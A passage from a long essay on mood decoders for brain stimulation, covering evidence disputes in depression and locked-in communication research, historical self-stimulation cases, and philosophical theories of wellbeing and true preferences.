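Supporters of the treatment reasonably reply that the benefits may take longer to appear than a blinded phase lasts. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites a pooled analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders. Krystal and colleagues blame the fixed site and argue for personalised treatment. Either explanation could be right, but no large controlled trial based on either has yet shown a clear benefit. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) still classes the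 evidence for closed-loop stimulation in depression as exploratory, but calls the approach established for epilepsy and chronic pain.

Even a successful sham-controlled trial would not test the biomarker, because the stimulation might help regardless of when it is delivered. To test the biomarker, a trial would need to compare stimulation triggered by it with the same amount of stimulation delivered at random times.

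### Opposite patterns under one diagnosis

A University of Helsinki study suggests that depression looks different in different brains. That would make it harder for researchers to calibrate a decoder on patients who can describe their mood and then use it on patients who can't. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, to measure how closely activity in different brain regions was synchronised. According to Neuroscience News' *Five Brain Profiles of Depression Identified* (2026), they compared 263 people with major depression and 75 healthy people, and sorted the patients into five groups.

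Synchronisation was unusually strong in one group, whose members often had serious problems with drugs or alcohol. In another group, with prominent symptoms of post-traumatic stress, it was much weaker than normal across large parts of the brain. A decoder that used strong synchronisation as its sign of depression would classify the first group as depressed and the second as healthy. Strength did not simply follow severity either, since one of the groups with severe symptoms had a mixture of strong and weak connections.

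These are differences between people, so they don't show that any one person's signal is unreliable over time. Sorting methods will find groups in almost any data, so the five profiles need to be confirmed in new patients. Still, the profiles fit the approach of Scangos and colleagues, who looked for a separate biomarker in each patient. The signal that Alagapan and colleagues found carried over from patient to patient, but all five of their patients had electrodes in the same place and had responded to the same treatment.

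### The locked-in papers

Some patients can't give any ratings. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can progress to the completely locked-in state, in which a person can't control any muscle, including those that move the eyes. EEG interfaces had failed for people in this state, although they had worked for people who could still move a little.

*Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported a way to communicate with completely locked-in patients. Its senior author was Niels Birbaumer, a well-known brain researcher at the University of Tübingen. Four patients, two completely locked in and two close to it, listened to questions about their lives and thought "yes" or "no". Light sensors measured blood oxygen in the front and middle of the brain, and a decoder turned the measurements into answers. The reported accuracy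 was above 70%.

Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher at the same university, analysed the team's released data. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, Spüler (2019) found no significant difference between any patient's "yes" and "no" responses. A decoder trained on the data was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and did not do significantly better than chance on any of 42 days.

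The original team made a statistical mistake. They averaged each of the 20 sensor channels over all questions and sessions, then tested whether the "yes" averages differed from the "no" averages, treating the channels as 20 separate pieces of evidence. But channels on one head rise and fall together. If twenty thermometers in one room all show that Tuesday was warmer than Wednesday, that is still only one comparison between two days. Spüler demonstrated the problem by shuffling the "yes" and "no" labels at random, which should have removed any real effect. The original method found a significant difference in all ten shuffles.

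Spüler had raised the matter in 2018. The DFG, Germany's largest research funder, investigated and found scientific misconduct by Birbaumer and Chaudhary. According to DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), they hadn't filmed all the examinations, contrary to what the paper stated, and had left out a good deal of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. In December 2019 the journal's editors retracted the paper (*Retraction*, 2019) and the team's reply to Spüler (in a second *Retraction*). Birbaumer stood by the work and sued the DFG. The two sides settled in 2022. The sanctions ended on 1 January 2023, and the court never made a final ruling on the misconduct (DFG, 2022).

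The DFG left open whether completely locked-in people can communicate, and better evidence appeared in the year of the settlement. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient enabled via auditory neurofeedback training* (2022), another study involving Birbaumer, surgeons implanted two arrays of 64 electrodes in the brain of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. He learned to change the firing rate of his neurons using sounds as feedback, which let him choose letters one at a time and spell out what he needed. This is stronger evidence than a run of yes-or-no answers because random letters rarely form a request, but it comes from only one patient.

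Other patients in this state may not be fully conscious. Spüler noted that their dominant brain rhythms slow down, which might mean impaired thinking. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome for end stage Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2025) argues for that interpretation in a series of cases. But a failed attempt to communicate is weak evidence that a patient isn't fully conscious. The same work describes a listening-based interface that 17 of 18 healthy people could operate, but five of seven patients with severe motor disability could not, including all three who were locked in after a brainstem injury.

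### Deliberate answers from unresponsive patients

Brain injury can also leave people aware but unable to show it. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (2025) describes an early demonstration in which a patient who seemed unresponsive answered questions about his life while in a brain scanner. He imagined playing tennis for "yes" and walking around his house for "no", and answered five of six questions correctly.

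Hospitals can't keep a patient in a scanner, so Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University used EEG, which intensive care units already have at the bedside. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes the study, which the university announced in October 2026. The team tested 41 unresponsive patients within days of an acute brain injury. Each patient heard a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change the tone's frequency by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analysed the EEG and adjusted the tone as they tried.

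About one in three managed it, including every patient in whom a separate examination had already found signs of hidden consciousness. This agreement between two tests makes it less likely that the successes were flukes. The other patients may have been unconscious, but may also have been asleep or unable to hear or understand the instructions.

So far the patients have controlled a tone but have not answered questions. Claassen calls this a first step and hopes that patients will eventually be able to tell doctors whether they are hungry or in pain.

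### Reading the mood of someone who cannot confirm it

All these patients used brain activity to send deliberate signals. The computer had to recognise an attempt to move a hand or imagine tennis, but it didn't have to detect what the patient felt. A doctor can therefore check the method by asking questions with known answers, such as whether the patient has a sister, and counting how many responses are correct.

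Suppose the channel is right 75% of the time on such questions. The doctor can then ask "Are you in pain?" five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 90% of the time if the mistakes are independent. Asking nine times raises this to about 95%. Without such a check, the doctor would have the same problem as the 2017 team, whose decoder would have produced "yes" or "no" to every question whether or not the patient was answering.

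Doctors can't check a mood decoder against a known fact, as they could with the question about the sister. They could see how it reacts when they do something almost everyone dislikes, such as suctioning an airway, but a few seconds of discomfort wouldn't show whether it can detect that a patient has been miserable all month. If a patient has never been able to rate their mood during the recordings, the only option is to use a decoder trained on other people. The Helsinki profiles show that this is risky even among people who share a diagnosis, and a severe brain injury makes it riskier.

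When a patient can speak, a biomarker has a more modest use, and the evidence for it is reasonably good. After calibration, it can track that person's depressive symptoms between appointments and prompt a doctor to ask how things are going. If the patient's answer and the signal disagree, the doctor can investigate and recalibrate. Recalibration will probably be necessary from time to time, since Scangos and colleagues don't yet know how far a biomarker drifts over the years.

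The hardest case lies between these two. A person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis could calibrate a decoder while they can still answer with their eyes, and leave it running after they lose that ability. This is far better than using a decoder calibrated on someone else, and it might work well at first. But the disease changes the brain's rhythms, and a decoder that relied on slow oscillations could register that change as a change in mood. Nobody could tell the difference unless the patient gained another way to answer.

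## Is a patient who scores higher better off?

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a decoder that always showed exactly how a patient felt. A higher wellbeing score would then mean that the patient felt better. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the patient was better off, because they disagree about what wellbeing is. They use the word for how well a life is going for the person living it. Most hold one of three kinds of theory, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

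### Pleasure, desires and lists

Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill are the classic examples, and Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) defines happiness as "pleasure, and the absence of pain". If hedonists are right, the perfect decoder measures wellbeing itself, and the machine's target, W₁ + W₂ + … + W_T, is the patient's total future wellbeing, provided that T covers the rest of the patient's life. A hedonist would object to an exoskeleton that made every exercise easy, but only because the patient would later lose more pleasure from having a weak arm than they gained from the easier exercises.

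Mill thought that some pleasures were better in kind than others. He wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", a line that the neuroscientists Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) quote. To satisfy Mill, a decoder would have to measure what the patient was enjoying as well as how much.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want actually happens. Feeling satisfied isn't enough. Suppose a woman in hospital wants her son to stay sober, but he has started drinking again and nobody has told her. She feels fine, but on this theory she is worse off than her score suggests, because her desire is frustrated. (Most desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if well informed.) People generally want to feel good, so the machine would often help them, but feeling good is only one of the things they want.

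Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. Pleasure is usually on the list too. A machine that lifted a patient's mood would therefore improve one item but might damage others, for example if the patient became too contented to call friends. One objection is that someone other than the patient writes the list. Schermer (2011) argues in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* that a purely objective assessment leaves too little room for the patient's own point of view.

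Parfit suspected that each theory was partly right. Perhaps what is good for someone is to engage in worthwhile things, and to want and enjoy doing so.

### Mood and life satisfaction

Psychologists mostly measure wellbeing with questionnaires. *The Future of Technology in Positive Psychology* (Yaden, Eichstaedt and Medaglia, 2018) divides the best-known ones into two types. Affect scales measure which emotions people have felt recently, and satisfaction scales measure how they judge their lives overall. The same person can score high on one type and low on the other.

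Imagine two people recovering from strokes who rate their mood from 0 to 10 five times a day. Anna's ratings average 3.6 for the day, because her exercises hurt and the afternoons are dull. But she rates her life as a whole at 8, because she can button her own coat again and expects to be back in her choir by spring. Ben's exoskeleton does most of the moving for him, and his mood ratings average 7.6. He rates his life at 3, because he was a carpenter and is no closer to holding a chisel. A machine that maximised momentary mood would learn to give Anna the kind of treatment Ben gets.

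Life satisfaction can also serve as a theory of wellbeing. Schermer favours the version by the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who held that people are doing well when they judge that their lives are going well and experience them as fulfilling. Sumner also required that they know the facts about their lives and judge by values that are their own.

Such judgements can surprise outsiders. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than their eyes. On a scale from −5 to +5, anchored to the worst and best periods of their lives before the illness, 72% rated themselves as happy, averaging +3. The rest averaged −4, and 7% of all respondents wished for euthanasia. Happier patients may have been more willing to answer, and some may have lowered their expectations. Still, anyone who judged these people's wellbeing by what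 they could no longer do would have been wrong about most of them.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine connected to your brain can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and while connected you'll believe they are real. If only experiences mattered, you would lose nothing by connecting for life. But Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things rather than just seem to do them, to be a certain kind of person, and to live in contact with reality.

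Schermer thinks the argument may apply even more strongly to brain stimulation. Nozick's machine at least gives its user the experience of having written a novel, while an electrode, in Schermer's terms, causes happiness without giving the patient a reason for it.

But people may refuse because of status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door, apologises, explains that you have been in an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people care most about reality, nearly all of them should say yes.

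When De Brigard told students only that their lives were simulated, 46% chose to stay connected. That rose to 87% when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half stayed when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes many of the answers to Nozick's question to status quo bias and risk aversion. However, leaving the machine might mean losing everyone you know, which is a good reason to stay. The Monaco result is also hard for hedonists to explain, because half the students turned down a life that presumably offered more pleasure.

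In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers likewise argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to connect. In later surveys, Weijers separated the possible influences. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12 points. Specifying that the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine, so that neither option was the status quo, added another 12. With all three changes, a little over half chose the machine, compared with about one in six for Nozick's original story.

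So people's refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine are much weaker evidence than they first seem, although status quo bias alone accounts for only 12 of those 40 points. The surveys don't show that hedonism is right either, because over 40% of people still chose reality for the stranger, even when there was no change to fear and the alternative was a more pleasant life.

### Two patients who kept pressing

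Some real patients have had a button that stimulated their own brains. The most famous, known as B-19, was treated by the psychiatrist Robert Heath in New Orleans. B-19 was 24, had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression. He was gay, and Heath used the stimulation in a now infamous attempt to make him attracted to women. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reported that the stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. B-19 pressed the button more than a thousand times in one session and protested when the researchers took it away.

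*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations. According to the passages in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she eventually stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current, although high settings had set off episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged to have her access limited, then demanded the device back.

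If a machine had used button presses as its reward, both patients would have looked like great successes. A hedonist would also have to count them as successes if the pleasure from the presses outweighed the harm, but whether the presses brought pleasure is a question about the brain.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge has argued for decades that wanting a thing and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. He uses "liking" for the pleasure of having something and "wanting" for the pull that makes a person or animal go after it, which can be strong even when the thing gives no pleasure.

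Animals can't describe pleasure, so Berridge and Kringelbach look at their faces. Newborn babies, apes and rats stick out their tongues at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. In rats, tiny drug injections into "hedonic hotspots" in the brain increase the reactions to sweetness. Stimulating other places with electrodes makes rats eat much more without increasing those reactions, so the rats want the food more but don't seem to like it more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, notes a similar result in people. Blocking the brain chemical dopamine reduced how much they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it.

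In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) made rats want something painful. They put the rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave an electric shock. In some rats, a laser activated neurons in the amygdala whenever they came within two centimetres of the rod. Untreated rats averaged fewer than two shocks a day over three days and learned to keep away, while the stimulated rats took about 14 a day. Duller pain alone wouldn't explain why the stimulated rats also climbed over a barrier about ten times in 20 minutes to reach the rod. When the researchers switched the laser off, the attraction mostly disappeared.

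About 40% of these rats made no effort to obtain the laser stimulation on its own, yet they were still drawn to the rod. For them, at least, the stimulation seems to have made the rod attractive without being rewarding in itself.

Berridge and Kringelbach apply the distinction to the two patients. Heath's report doesn't quote B-19 as saying the current felt good. The current made him want sex and want to press the button again, but it never gave him an orgasm or took the place of sex. The woman with the thalamic electrode described intense thirst and erotic sensations with "an undercurrent of anxiety". Heath had reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

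This is a good argument against inferring pleasure from the pressing, but it is less convincing as evidence that there was no pleasure. Some electrodes probably do produce pleasure. Moan and Heath state that B-19 reported it, though they don't quote him, and Portenoy and colleagues call the woman's response pleasurable. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 review, cites surgeons whose heroin-dependent patients felt a heroin-like euphoria during stimulation.

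Other outward signs can mislead. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator made him laugh. He found it funny at first, then annoying, and finally asked the doctors to stop, but a machine that measured wellbeing by laughter would have continued the stimulation.

### The man who asked to be happier

The case of a man in Tübingen, Germany, provides clearer evidence of pleasure, because he rated how he felt. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues discussed it in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it. The man was 33 and had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety. A stimulator in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had relieved his symptoms fairly well. After a battery change, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him for ratings from 1 to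 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

A machine rewarded for happiness minus anxiety would have chosen 4 volts, a setting at which the man said he felt as if he were high on drugs. He and Synofzik instead agreed on 3 volts, which brought his happiness and anxiety to about normal levels and drained the battery less. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting so that he could be a little happier in the coming weeks.

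Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for natural changes of mood, so that good events could still feel good. In the paper, the three clinicians compared the stimulator to a pacemaker, whose settings patients don't choose either. They objected to raising someone's happiness with a current because nobody had shown it would benefit the person, too much could tip into mania, and the treatment was expensive. They didn't think the practice was wrong in itself. The man eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

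The pacemaker comparison is weak, because a cardiologist can know more about a patient's heart rhythm than the patient does, while this man knew his own mood better than anyone else did. The worry about evidence is stronger, because a score of ten out of ten during a short test shows very little about what he could do, or how he would feel, after a month at 4 volts.

Schermer discusses an even harder case, from the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys. A young woman received a stimulator for OCD. At one setting her compulsions were as bad as before, but she suddenly felt very happy and asked to keep it. Denys switched it off, telling her that the job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. Whether a doctor may overrule such a request is a question about paternalism, but the theories of wellbeing also disagree about whether the setting was good for her:

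| Patient | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-19 | Better off during the session if he felt pleasure, not if he only wanted to press | Wish to press satisfied | No clear gain beyond any pleasure | Unknown |
| Woman with the thalamic electrode | Probably worse off, given her anxiety and ill health | Worse off, if her wish to lose access counts for more | Worse off in health, family life and activity | Almost certainly worse off |
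| Man in Tübingen at 4 volts | Better off if the feeling lasts without causing harm | Better off, if he would still want it when well informed | Depends on how he would live | Depends on his verdict after some weeks |
| Woman with OCD | Better off | Wish to feel well satisfied, wish to be free of compulsions not | Hardly better off | Depends on her informed verdict |

The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode is a bigger problem for desire theories than for other theories of wellbeing. She satisfied a strong desire all day long, so if wellbeing were the total of satisfied desires, she would have been very well off. Parfit made the same point with an imaginary offer to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every day with a powerful desire for another dose, and you would always be given one. Hardly anyone would accept, although the drug would bring a satisfied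 desire every morning. Parfit's solution was to count only desires about how one's life as a whole should go. By that standard the woman was badly off, because at least some of the time she wanted a life without the dial.

Schermer applies Sumner's theory to the woman with OCD. If the woman knew that the current was causing her happiness and that her compulsions still dominated her days, she would probably conclude that her life had not improved. But Schermer accepts that the woman might reasonably decide otherwise. If no other treatment helped, she could be choosing between being happy and being miserable, and would be disabled either way.

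### Grief and severe depression

These cases concern pleasure that seems to lack a good reason. A machine can also remove a bad feeling that there is good reason for. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it suits what it is about, as fear suits a real danger and grief suits the death of somebody you loved. An emotion can be fitting without being useful. Grief may do nothing for the mourner, but many people think something would be wrong with a widow who felt nothing.

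Suppose a patient's husband dies while she has a stimulator like the one Scangos and colleagues used. If her grief pushes the brain signal past the device's threshold, the device will respond as it would to her illness. A learning machine with a perfect decoder would also respond to her grief, and would go further, because sadness lowers the score whatever it is about. Yaden and colleagues warn that adjusting people's emotional thresholds could separate their feelings from their assessment of their circumstances.

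A hedonist can reply that a fitting emotion may still be bad for the person who has it. Grief hurts, and the widow is worse off for hurting, even if we would think less of her for not grieving. On this view, the only reasons to leave her grief alone are practical, such as that it prompts friends to visit. A desire theorist would ask what she wants, and she may well want to mourn. An objective list theorist could say that loving a person includes minding when they die, so a machine that stopped her minding would take away part of her love.

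The hedonist's second reply, which matters more in a clinic, is that severe depression is bad on every theory of wellbeing. It is painful, keeps people from getting most of what they want, and wrecks friendships and work, and hardly anyone who has it is satisfied with life. So doctors can treat it without first settling what wellbeing is. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that what they do from there is up to them. The theories would then disagree mainly about what counts as better above zero, which is where the man in Tübingen wanted to go.

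This is mostly right, but it assumes that the rest of a patient's life improves when their mood does. That is reasonable in depression, because low mood is much of what keeps people in bed and away from their friends. It failed for the woman with OCD, who was still seriously ill when her mood soared. The zero point can also be hard to locate, since a recent widow may cry, sleep badly and lose her appetite much as a depressed patient does. Even if a decoder measured her mood perfectly, clinicians would still need information from outside her brain to know that somebody had died.

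## Which preferences are a person's true preferences?

If a desire theory of wellbeing is right, a machine should give patients what they want. But a patient can want incompatible things. Ruth, for example, is using an exoskeleton to relearn how to lift her arm after a stroke. She grimaces whenever it adds resistance. She usually skips the hardest exercise when her therapist makes it optional, but says yes when the therapist asks whether to keep it in her programme. After reading about how arms recover and thinking over the past month, she tells her sister she is glad the therapist pushes her.

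| Kind of preference | Evidence in Ruth's case | What a machine following it would do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary reaction | Her grimace, or the brain response that goes with it | Ease off | It reflects how the exercise feels, not what it is for |
| Revealed preference | She skips the exercise when she can | Drop the exercise | Tiredness, habit and the way the therapist offers the choice all affect it |
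| Stated preference | She says yes | Keep the exercise | She may want to please the therapist |
| Reflective preference | Her view on Sunday | Keep the exercise and push her | It is hard to observe, and may be hindsight |

Ruth's reflective preference may not be her true one. She might have felt differently on Sunday if her arm hadn't improved, and being glad afterwards isn't the same as having agreed beforehand. A machine also can't observe what she would think under ideal conditions, so its designers have to infer her reflective preference from the other three.

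### Predicting choices from brain scans

Economists usually rely on revealed preferences. They observe people's choices and work out what ranking of the options would explain them. In 2004 Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that economists should also study the brain, an approach known as neuroeconomics.

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) tested whether brain activity could substitute for choices that nobody had observed. Participants viewed pictures of snacks in a brain scanner without choosing between them, and later made real choices. The researchers fitted a statistical model linking the scans to the choices for some of the snacks, then used it to predict choices involving the snacks they had left out. They also tried to predict the choices of new groups of people. The predictions beat chance by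 enough for the researchers to call the approach feasible, but they fall far short of showing that scans can replace choices.

Bernheim (2009), in *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making*, explains when such a method would be useful. Economists mostly want to know how conditions such as prices and taxes affect what people do. The difference between two theories of the brain matters for that purpose only if they predict different choices, and then economists can compare them using ordinary data. But when ordinary data are missing or poor, brain recordings might help. A patient who can't move or speak is an extreme case. A prediction of what she would choose could be valuable to her doctors, although predicting snack choices is about as easy a test as the red dot in the cursor experiment.

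### Can brain data settle what is good for someone?

Predicting a person's choice does not show that the choice is good for them. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the idea that economists should measure welfare by "true utility", which is what makes people happy, instead of "choice utility", which explains their decisions. They write that in standard economics, x is better than y for a person if and only if the person would choose x over y when given the chance, so welfare is "synonymous with choice behavior".

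They mean this as a definition, though it sounds like a bold claim about human nature. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides, Pesendorfer argues that nobody can disprove a definition. Critics can only propose a different one, and Pesendorfer thinks neuroeconomists have none to offer. Pesendorfer adds that brain evidence can't refute standard economic models either, because the models make no assumptions about the brain.

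Defining welfare is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure it directly with a brain scan, because no scan can show that activity in the reward system is what makes a patient's life go well.

The definition itself is much less useful in a hospital. By this standard, the woman with the thalamic electrode was better off with her dial whenever she turned it, and better off without it whenever she asked for limits. A doctor can't use the definition to decide which choice to support.

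Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that economists don't rely on choices alone to judge welfare. In Schipper's example, a black box picks x over y, so by Gul and Pesendorfer's definition x is better for whatever is inside. The box turns out to contain a machine. Most economists would find it absurd to include the machine's welfare in their calculations, so they must be using some information other than its choices. Offering the box more choices wouldn't distinguish the machine from a person, because for any finite set of options an engineer could build a machine that chooses exactly as a given human does.

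Schipper argues that even if some sophisticated machines have welfare, we couldn't identify them from their choices. No general procedure can determine, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy even a basic list of consistency rules. The proof is based on Alan Turing's result that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

### A decoder trained on choices copies their flaws

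Suppose engineers build a decoder that predicts Ruth's choices from her brain activity. If c = 1 when she skips the exercise and c = 0 when she does it, the best possible decoder outputs

D(x) = P(c = 1 | x),

the probability that she skips, given the brain recording x. Nothing in this formula refers to whether skipping was a good idea, or whether she would endorse it later.

Suppose Ruth has 20 optional sessions and skips the exercise in 12 of them. On reflection, she would have wanted to exercise in 18 and rest in the other two, which were among the 12 she skipped. A decoder that predicts all 20 choices correctly matches her reflective preference in only ten sessions: the eight in which she exercised and the two in which she would have wanted to rest. A crude rule that always answers "exercise" would predict only eight of her choices but match her reflective preference in 18 sessions. Improving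 the decoder's accuracy at predicting her choices would make it worse at matching the reflective preferences that matter to her.

Something as ordinary as the time of day can influence what people choose. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), which *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar over an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. This was true whatever the delivery time. A decoder trained on the late-afternoon choices would predict Mars bars more often than one trained on choices made after lunch.

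As with mood ratings, random slips average out over many choices, but regular influences such as hunger don't. Brain activity may well contain information about Ruth's longer-term aims that her choices don't reveal. But a decoder trained to predict choices uses that information only where it improves the predictions. To recover her reflective preferences, the engineers would have to train it on something else, perhaps what she says on Sundays, and they would first need a reason to trust those statements.

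### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt offered one answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, for things such as rest, food or a drug, and second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that he doesn't accept as his own will.

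Ruth is in a milder version of this situation. By the eleventh repetition she wants to stop, but she also wants to act on her wish to recover instead. If Frankfurt is right, a device that ends the exercise when it detects her desire to stop is satisfying a desire she is trying to overcome.

It is hard to explain why the second-order desire should have more authority than the first-order one. Ruth might also have a third-order desire to be less hard on herself, and a fourth-order desire about that. If every desire needs approval from a higher one, the series never ends, but if the second-order desire needs no approval, it isn't clear why the first-order one did. Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and that being higher-order doesn't make it a value.

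Frankfurt replied that people can end the series by committing themselves. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who keeps getting the same answer, and has no reason to doubt it, can reasonably stop checking.

That is a believable account of how people make up their minds, but it doesn't guarantee that the result deserves respect. A man brought up to think that rest is laziness might exercise through dangerous pain without inner conflict, and so pass Frankfurt's test more easily than Ruth does. Brain stimulation raises a further problem, because it might alter the higher-order desires too.

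### What a fully informed patient would want

Other philosophers hold that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have with better information. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a process called cognitive psychotherapy, in which people repeatedly and vividly bring to mind the relevant facts about what they want. Brandt calls the desires that survive this process rational. Ruth, for example, might picture her arm a year from now with and without the exercise, think about the pain, and consider the chance that the effort will fail.

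Vividness can mislead, though. A patient who repeatedly watched detailed films of a bowel operation might stop wanting the operation, even if it would save her life. That wouldn't show that her original desire was irrational.

Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what an informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Similarly, an informed Ruth might not enjoy or desire the operation any more than the patient with the films does, but she could still advise her actual self to have it.

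David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, questions whether anyone could be informed enough to compare whole lives. To judge how good a life would be for her, a person has to know what it is like to live it. But living some lives partly consists in not knowing about others. Someone who has tried every modern career can't also know what it is like to be an Amish person who has never considered another way of life. Trying the lives one after another wouldn't work, because each would change how the next one felt. Wiping her memory between lives would leave her unable to compare them.

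In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that becoming fully informed could change a person's character so much that her actual self would have no reason to accept her informed self's advice. For example, a woman who values her religious faith may not care what she would want after experiencing a thousand lives without it.

These objections are most damaging when the choice is between whole ways of living. Lonnie needs to know one fact about dehydration, and learning it won't change who he is. Ruth needs to know roughly what the exercise does for her arm. The man in Tübingen who wanted more current is a harder case, because he would have to compare life at two levels of happiness, and each might change what he cared about.

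### Preferences that adapt

Information doesn't help much in identifying true preferences when people have stopped wanting what they can't get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from deliberate changes of aim, such as a pianist's decision to take up composing after losing a hand. The fox, unlike the pianist, doesn't notice why his preference changes.

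In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural India who had not thought of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme taught them about it. A satisfaction survey would have missed much of what was wrong. Nussbaum concludes that policy should secure a list of basic capabilities, such as being able to be well nourished and to take part in politics, rather than depend only on what people prefer.

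A wellbeing machine could easily make the same mistake as the survey. If a patient in an understaffed care home has stopped hoping to go outside, her mood may be steady and her score acceptable. Nothing in those measurements would then lead the machine to flag the locked garden door.

But outsiders can also be wrong to treat contentment as a symptom. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outside observers tended to assume that their lives were bad. The people with locked-in syndrome who rated themselves as happy are a more dramatic example.

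One possible explanation is that disabled people use the rating scale differently, so that "good" means "good considering my condition". Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested something close to this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They had 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 matched healthy people record their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods hardly differed, but healthy people asked to imagine being on dialysis expected to feel much worse. Because people rated their moods in the moment, the result is harder to explain by a generous overall judgement, but the patients may still have used the mood scale differently.

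Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* that critics can't dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive simply because those people are disabled. That would assume that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. Critics would need independent evidence, for example that the person lacks information or that others have punished her for asking for more. The care home case includes such evidence, since the patient stopped asking because nobody came. Most of the people Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed had given up some activities and found others, which makes them more like Elster's pianist than the fox.

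### The inner rational agent

All of these accounts are attempts to derive better preferences from the ones people have. Many economists have a similar project, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They try to identify mistakes in people's decisions and work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

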